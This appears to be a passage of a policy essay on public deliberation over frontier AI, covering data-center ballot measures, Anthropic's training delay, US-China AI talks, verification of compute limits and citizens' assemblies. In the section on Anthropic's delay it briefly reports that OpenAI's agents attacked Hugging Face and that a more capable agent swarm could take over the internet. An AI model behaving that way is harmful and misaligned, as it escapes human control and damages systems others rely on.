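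The companies' reply works reasonably well for questions about chatbot behavior, which their own staff would otherwise settle alone, but not for the decision to build superintelligence. Someone who agrees to let a chatbot remember conversations has not agreed to the training of a superintelligence, and a company would be misleading people if it treated the first answer as support for the second.

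There is little sign so far that such consultations have earned the companies much trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, people preferred international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientists to the companies. The consultations may be more useful to the companies in dealing with governments, since a minister who wants to avoid regulation can point to a forum as proof that the industry is already listening.

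A company could answer much of the criticism by letting an independent body choose the question and by promising in advance to follow the result, or at least to explain publicly why it had not. Stanford's involvement gave Meta's forum independent researchers and published results, but no such promise. A company is unlikely to let a panel decide whether to train its next model, because its directors answer to investors and its competitors would keep training theirs. Governments would have to give a panel that kind of influence.

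### Data centers on the ballot

Voters have had more power over data centers. On November 3, 2026, they voted on 41 local measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, finds that they sided against data centers in all but one.

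Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers. Five were complete bans, in California, Florida and Ohio. Another 12 were partial bans, some of which covered only large data centers, and three were six-month moratoriums in Maine. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers, including four to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory. Of the 32 with legal force, 31 had results that went against data centers.

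Some of these measures require a public decision before an investment. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require a vote before anyone builds a data center costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. Grove City, Ohio, will require one for any development that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, developers of the largest data centers must give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax breaks. The guarantees protect residents if a project fails.

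The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Applied Digital had begun building a $3 billion data center there the year before. Residents who already expected jobs and tax revenue from it had more to lose from new restrictions than people in a town where a company had only proposed to build. That would fit the lock-in theory, but one town is too little evidence to confirm it.

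The results do not amount to a national verdict, because Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures and data centers usually get onto the ballot only where people are already arguing about them. Still, opponents also won all six local votes held earlier in the year, and wins in places as different as Maine and Kansas suggest broad opposition. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to decide three more measures in December.

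Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. People who live near data centers also complain about the constant noise of cooling fans. A resident could have all these objections and still be enthusiastic about AI.

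The AI Policy Institute's survey helps estimate how much of the opposition to data centers is about AI itself. When asked to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no rules for their AI systems, 57% of voters chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. The institute then changed the second option to allowing data centers with safety, security and transparency rules for their AI, along with job protections such as retraining. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data centers.

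None of those rules would lower electricity bills, save water or reduce fan noise, yet they reduced support for the ban by a third. This suggests that a good part of the opposition comes from worries about AI, including lost jobs. The remaining supporters may care more about local harms, or may reject AI under any rules. The estimate is uncertain because the respondents were volunteers from online panels across the country, and probably few had faced a real proposal. Some may also have assumed that the rules would cover local harms.

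The ballot measures did not let voters allow a data center that ran existing models for hospitals while refusing one that trained new frontier models. Bans affect both kinds equally, so they are a crude way to express a view about superintelligence. A company that loses in one town can also look for another, so bans will change where companies build more than what they build, unless refusals become common enough to make sites scarce.

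## Whether a country can stop to deliberate while its rivals go on

The most serious objection to public deliberation on AI is that a rival will not wait for it to end. How much this matters depends on how long the deliberation lasts, how large the country's lead is, and how much work stops in the meantime.

### How much of a lead a deliberation would use up

Public deliberation can take less than a year. The Cambridge review board finished its work in four months and the French climate assembly in nine, although Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. But the best Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind the best American ones. If every American developer stopped all work for four months while China kept its normal pace, an eight-month lead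 would shrink to four months and a three-month lead would become a one-month deficit. A nine-month halt would eliminate the American lead in either case.

A government can deliberate without stopping all work, however. It can let research continue and hold back only the next commitment, such as a subsidy, a building permit or permission to start a very large training run. Deliberation then delays a project only if the project would otherwise have been ready to go ahead. Suppose a company needs six months to design a data center and arrange its power before it can apply for a permit. A four-month deliberation that starts alongside the design work will be over before the company applies, but one that starts on the day of the application delays the data center by four months.

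An American halt might also slow Chinese companies, if they rely on American models. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). If half of Chinese progress depended on new American models, a four-month American halt would cut the lead by about two months instead of four. *America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that American laboratories could slow their public releases together and still keep their lead, but calls this speculation. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Until someone does, a government would be unwise to rely on this effect.

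### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has provided the best-documented example of a company slowing down alone. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he expects an extra year or two of research on them to greatly reduce the risk.

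Amodei also wants more time for "the necessary public deliberations". But the three steps he proposes are evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments, none of which is a deliberation.

Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had already forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No accident prompted Anthropic's delay. The company moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart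 and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months, a quarter of its lead, on making its systems safe. By that rule, a lead of six to 12 months would allow a delay of six weeks to three months, and Anthropic's delay is at the low end of that range.

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He and Amodei are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose a good deal of business by going six weeks without a new model, but its researchers can keep improving their methods, so the run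 that starts in January should be better than one started in November.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hoped the delay would give safety researchers more time, but it is rather encouraging for public deliberation, because it suggests that a country could hold back a training run without losing much ground. At the same rate, a four-month hold would postpone dangerous capabilities by six to nine days. The rate would probably rise during a longer hold, as researchers ran out of useful work to do without a larger model. But even at five times that rate, the hold would set the country back by a month to six weeks, so a country with an eight-month lead would still be ahead.

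A rule that applied to every new model would use up more of a country's lead. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five. If China did not follow the same rule, the delay in automating white-collar work would use up more than half of a six-month lead and all of a three-month one.

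Lifland thinks even this is far too short. In his view, developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligence reliably, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

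Lifland's plan uses the lead well if Beijing is willing to bargain, because a few months are enough to find out. If it isn't, the United States gives up those months and gains only what its safety researchers learn. The pause would also have to set American companies back enough for Beijing to believe in it. A setback of two or three days would do little to persuade a suspicious government.

### Who should set the pace

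One of Amodei's critics, Karpf (2026), objects to letting the head of an AI company decide how to slow down, but not to slowing down itself. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

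Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He asks who will pay the AI evaluators. He argues that if they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for engineering jobs, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people who have invested in the industry. He compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

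That is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluators, but it applies less to the law that Amodei outlined in November. He would make testing and embedded evaluators compulsory, and let the government block the release or internal training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not shield companies from lawsuits. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's leaked draft bill to override parts of state law, although Amodei allowed for exceptions by saying that states should be free to go further "in most areas". A legislature that accepts advice from Anthropic should therefore check what the company puts in its drafts.

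Many people inside the industry also want the government to act. In July, employees of several leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that the laboratories want government-backed rules that bind them all at once, with some way to check that a slowdown is real, because no laboratory can credibly slow down alone.

The Trump administration has not offered this. Trump dismissed the September proposal as a conspiracy that helps China. Later that month he agreed with Xi on an alert system for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The companies say only the government can slow them all down, while the president says slowing down would help a rival. Both are partly right, so supporters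 of a slowdown turn to talks with China.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalize it. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

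Xi then visited Washington. As the summit closed, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the meeting had produced no formal AI agreement. The next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the US would hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…*, 2026).

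The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the US and Chinese governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, but they did not promise to do so. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue about testing models and reporting serious incidents, with no commitment to slow down.

An incident channel can still keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two governments need only recognize that they share certain weaknesses and do not have to trust each other first. But earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds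 Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert.

The November round was supposed to deal with some of this. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, officials hoped to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what would follow if a side failed to report. Without a shared definition of major risk, one government might report an escaped model while the other treated the same event as a routine fault.

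It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But on November 24 *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. The leaders' meeting may have replaced it, or officials may have met quietly or postponed it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

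After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the earlier agreement on nuclear weapons. But "major" is vague, and a commander approving a machine's recommendation within seconds could count as human involvement. The understanding also does not limit how capable either side's AI may become. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

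Trump and Xi disagreed publicly about regulating AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control. China's foreign ministry had said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

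Xi may mean what he says, but cooperation is also an easier position for the country that is behind. If both countries froze their AI at its present level, the United States would stay ahead, and Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could keep it from catching up. If only the United States paused, China would gain, so Washington would refuse. A shared ceiling on capability would be a compromise. American developers would reach it first and stop, and Chinese developers could catch up but not pass them. The United States would give up its lead in return for protection from both countries' mistakes, so the deal would appeal only to an American government that took the danger very seriously.

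### What inspectors would have to check

Some of the experts Fortune describes want an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Inspectors would look for different things depending on what the two governments promised. The simplest promise is not to start any training run above a certain size. To check it, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what computations they are running.

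Finding the chips is the easier part. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count the chips that leave each factory and match them to data centers. Smuggling would leave gaps in the count, but a large cluster would be hard to hide because it uses so much power. A cluster of 50,000 chips, the number the Chinese food delivery company used, would need about 70 megawatts if each chip took 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling. That is enough for more than 50,000 American homes.

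A developer could more easily hide a forbidden run inside a declared data center, by claiming that the chips were serving customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch this in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see whether those copies matched the training that the developer had reported. If a forbidden run used 1% of the declared chips, a random sample of only 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run. But developers would have to build this feature into the chips and keep it safe from tampering, and it would not catch runs on undeclared chips.

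A pause in research would be much harder to verify than a pause in large training runs, because experiments can be small and satellites can't photograph a better algorithm. Research would also weaken a fixed limit on compute. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after two years a developer could use the largest permitted run to achieve what had previously required four times the compute. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

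To verify a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, inspectors would have to find out whether a company was secretly using its newest model to design the next one, which means reading internal records and talking to employees. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls the key step in making any slowdown verifiable, could do this work in American companies if their access were good enough. But Beijing is unlikely to let Americans read Alibaba's code, and Washington is just as unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic, where they might learn how to catch up. Each country might accept inspectors from a neutral country, or machines that confirm a few agreed facts without revealing anything else.

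Imperfect verification can still work if it catches cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If cheating takes six months to produce a dangerous lead and inspectors notice it after two, the other side has four months to act. A short agreement also limits what a government can gain by cheating. A government that cheated throughout a four-month joint pause would gain about four months at most, but it might gain far more by cheating on a ten-year treaty. Two governments could therefore try a short pause on large training runs, while each consulted its public or its experts, long before they were ready for a permanent limit.

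### Holding a decision open without stopping research

France already requires public debate before some large investments. A 1995 law created the National Commission for Public Debate, which has been an independent authority since 2002. Developers must refer the largest projects, such as railways and power stations, to the commission at an early stage. A debate lasts up to four months, and the commission can extend it by two. People may question whether the project should go ahead at all, as well as how. The commission then has two months to publish an account of the arguments, without taking a side. The developer has three more months to announce whether it will continue and what it will change. Without an extension, the process takes up to nine months from the start of the debate, but the developer can keep planning throughout.

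The French system has two features that would suit AI. It has deadlines, so opponents cannot prolong the debate forever, and it requires developers to answer publicly. But a developer may answer that it will carry on as before, and the system works badly when people think the state has already decided. In 2009 and 2010, protesters disrupted a national debate on nanotechnology because they believed the government had already committed to it. In January 2023, while the commission was holding a debate on six new nuclear reactors, the French Senate voted to remove a legal target for reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power. The commission protested that this made the debate look pointless. Politicians need to leave the question open for four months if they want citizens to take the debate seriously.

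American policy has moved the other way. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It tells agencies to look for ways to exempt such projects from the environmental studies on which they normally invite public comment. A project's size therefore helps it qualify for faster permits, whereas in France it brings the project before the public. Delay was a real problem, since full environmental studies took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, but a government could cut most of that time and still hold a four-month debate. In France too, a bill introduced in 2024 sought to speed up permits for large data centers.

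The United States could make the French procedure a condition for public money and permits. A company that wanted a subsidy, federal land or a government contract for a very large data center would first have to take part in a public debate and respond to it. This would give the public some influence over the next round of investment without slowing research. The requirement would not apply to a company that needed nothing from the federal government, though every large data center needs at least local permits and electricity. It would also cover the building more than the models inside, unless the government set conditions on what the company could train there.

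A standing citizens' body would be faster than a new assembly for each decision. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had one since 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot selects topics and calls assemblies to discuss them, and the regional parliament has to respond. Suppose a new assembly on AI would need three months to recruit members, two to teach them the basics and one to reach a conclusion. A standing body of trained members would need only the last month. Even if all research stopped while they met, they would use up one month of a six-month lead instead of all six. However, members who serve for a long time may become less like the public and friendlier with the people who brief them. Replacing a third of them every six months would limit this while keeping most of the experience.

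Lawmakers could also decide in advance what would trigger a vote. For example, once independent testers find that a model can carry out most AI research by itself, a law could bar its developer from starting a larger training run until Congress votes, while still allowing the developer to test the model. Amodei's waiting period would provide 60 to 90 days for this. Evaluators could report their findings, a standing citizens' body could advise on whether to go on, and lawmakers would have a specific model to consider instead of a distant possibility. Because only a few models would trigger a vote, the delay would be much shorter than under a rule that applied to all of them.

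It is hard to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and he prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Compute is easier to measure than ability, but it is a poorer guide to danger. Lawmakers would also have to say what happens if Congress fails to vote in time. If the hold continues, opponents can block a model by delaying the vote, and if it lapses, the developer's allies can delay the vote until the hold ends.

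| Design | What waits | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate before public money or a permit | One subsidy, contract or building | None if it starts early, otherwise four to nine months | Some companies can do without federal support |
| Standing citizens' body | Any decision that lawmakers refer to it | About one month | Members may grow close to the people who brief them |
| Vote at a capability threshold | The next larger training run | 60 to 90 days each time | Experts may disagree about whether a model has crossed it |

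Of these designs, only the threshold vote deals directly with the most powerful models, but it is also the easiest for a rival to exploit. A debate before public investment is the safest place to start, because it risks the least of a country's lead and governments could adopt it without waiting for better tests.

### Secret evidence and people abroad

Citizens who discuss frontier AI will want to know how close China is to the United States, but they cannot see what either country has kept private, such as unreleased models or military systems. American courts face a similar problem in espionage trials, where a judge can allow jurors to see an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. An assembly could also work from summaries, and an independent reviewer who had read the originals could tell members whether the summaries were fair. METR has a similar role with Anthropic, in that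 it can comment publicly on the company's cuts to its reports.

The reviewer should not work for an agency with a stake in the answer, as the US Air Force had in the dispute over the missile gap. A summary that left out some details would be better than a deliberation that ignored the rival or admitted only officials.

The rival would also learn from a public discussion. If Chinese developers knew that American companies could not start a large training run before June, they could plan around that date. But some of that openness is useful, because a government that wants China to show restraint in return has to let China see its own restraint. China's government could order a pause without asking its citizens, and could end one just as quickly. American negotiators would have to consider this when judging how far to trust a Chinese promise.

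People in other countries would share the danger but have no vote. The Espoo Convention of 1991 is a precedent for consulting them. It requires a government planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border to notify the affected countries and let their people comment. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had failed to do this properly before approving a nuclear power station at Hinkley Point. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and China is not a member. The convention does not give foreigners a veto, which is probably why governments were willing to accept it.

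A global assembly could include more people. In 2021, organizers of a climate assembly chose 100 members from around the world by lottery. A similar panel on AI that matched the world's population would have about 17 Chinese members and four Americans. The American and Chinese governments would not let such a panel decide what their companies may build. The panel could still tell both governments which risks people elsewhere refuse to accept, and it could meet during national debates, so hearing from it would not add to the delay.
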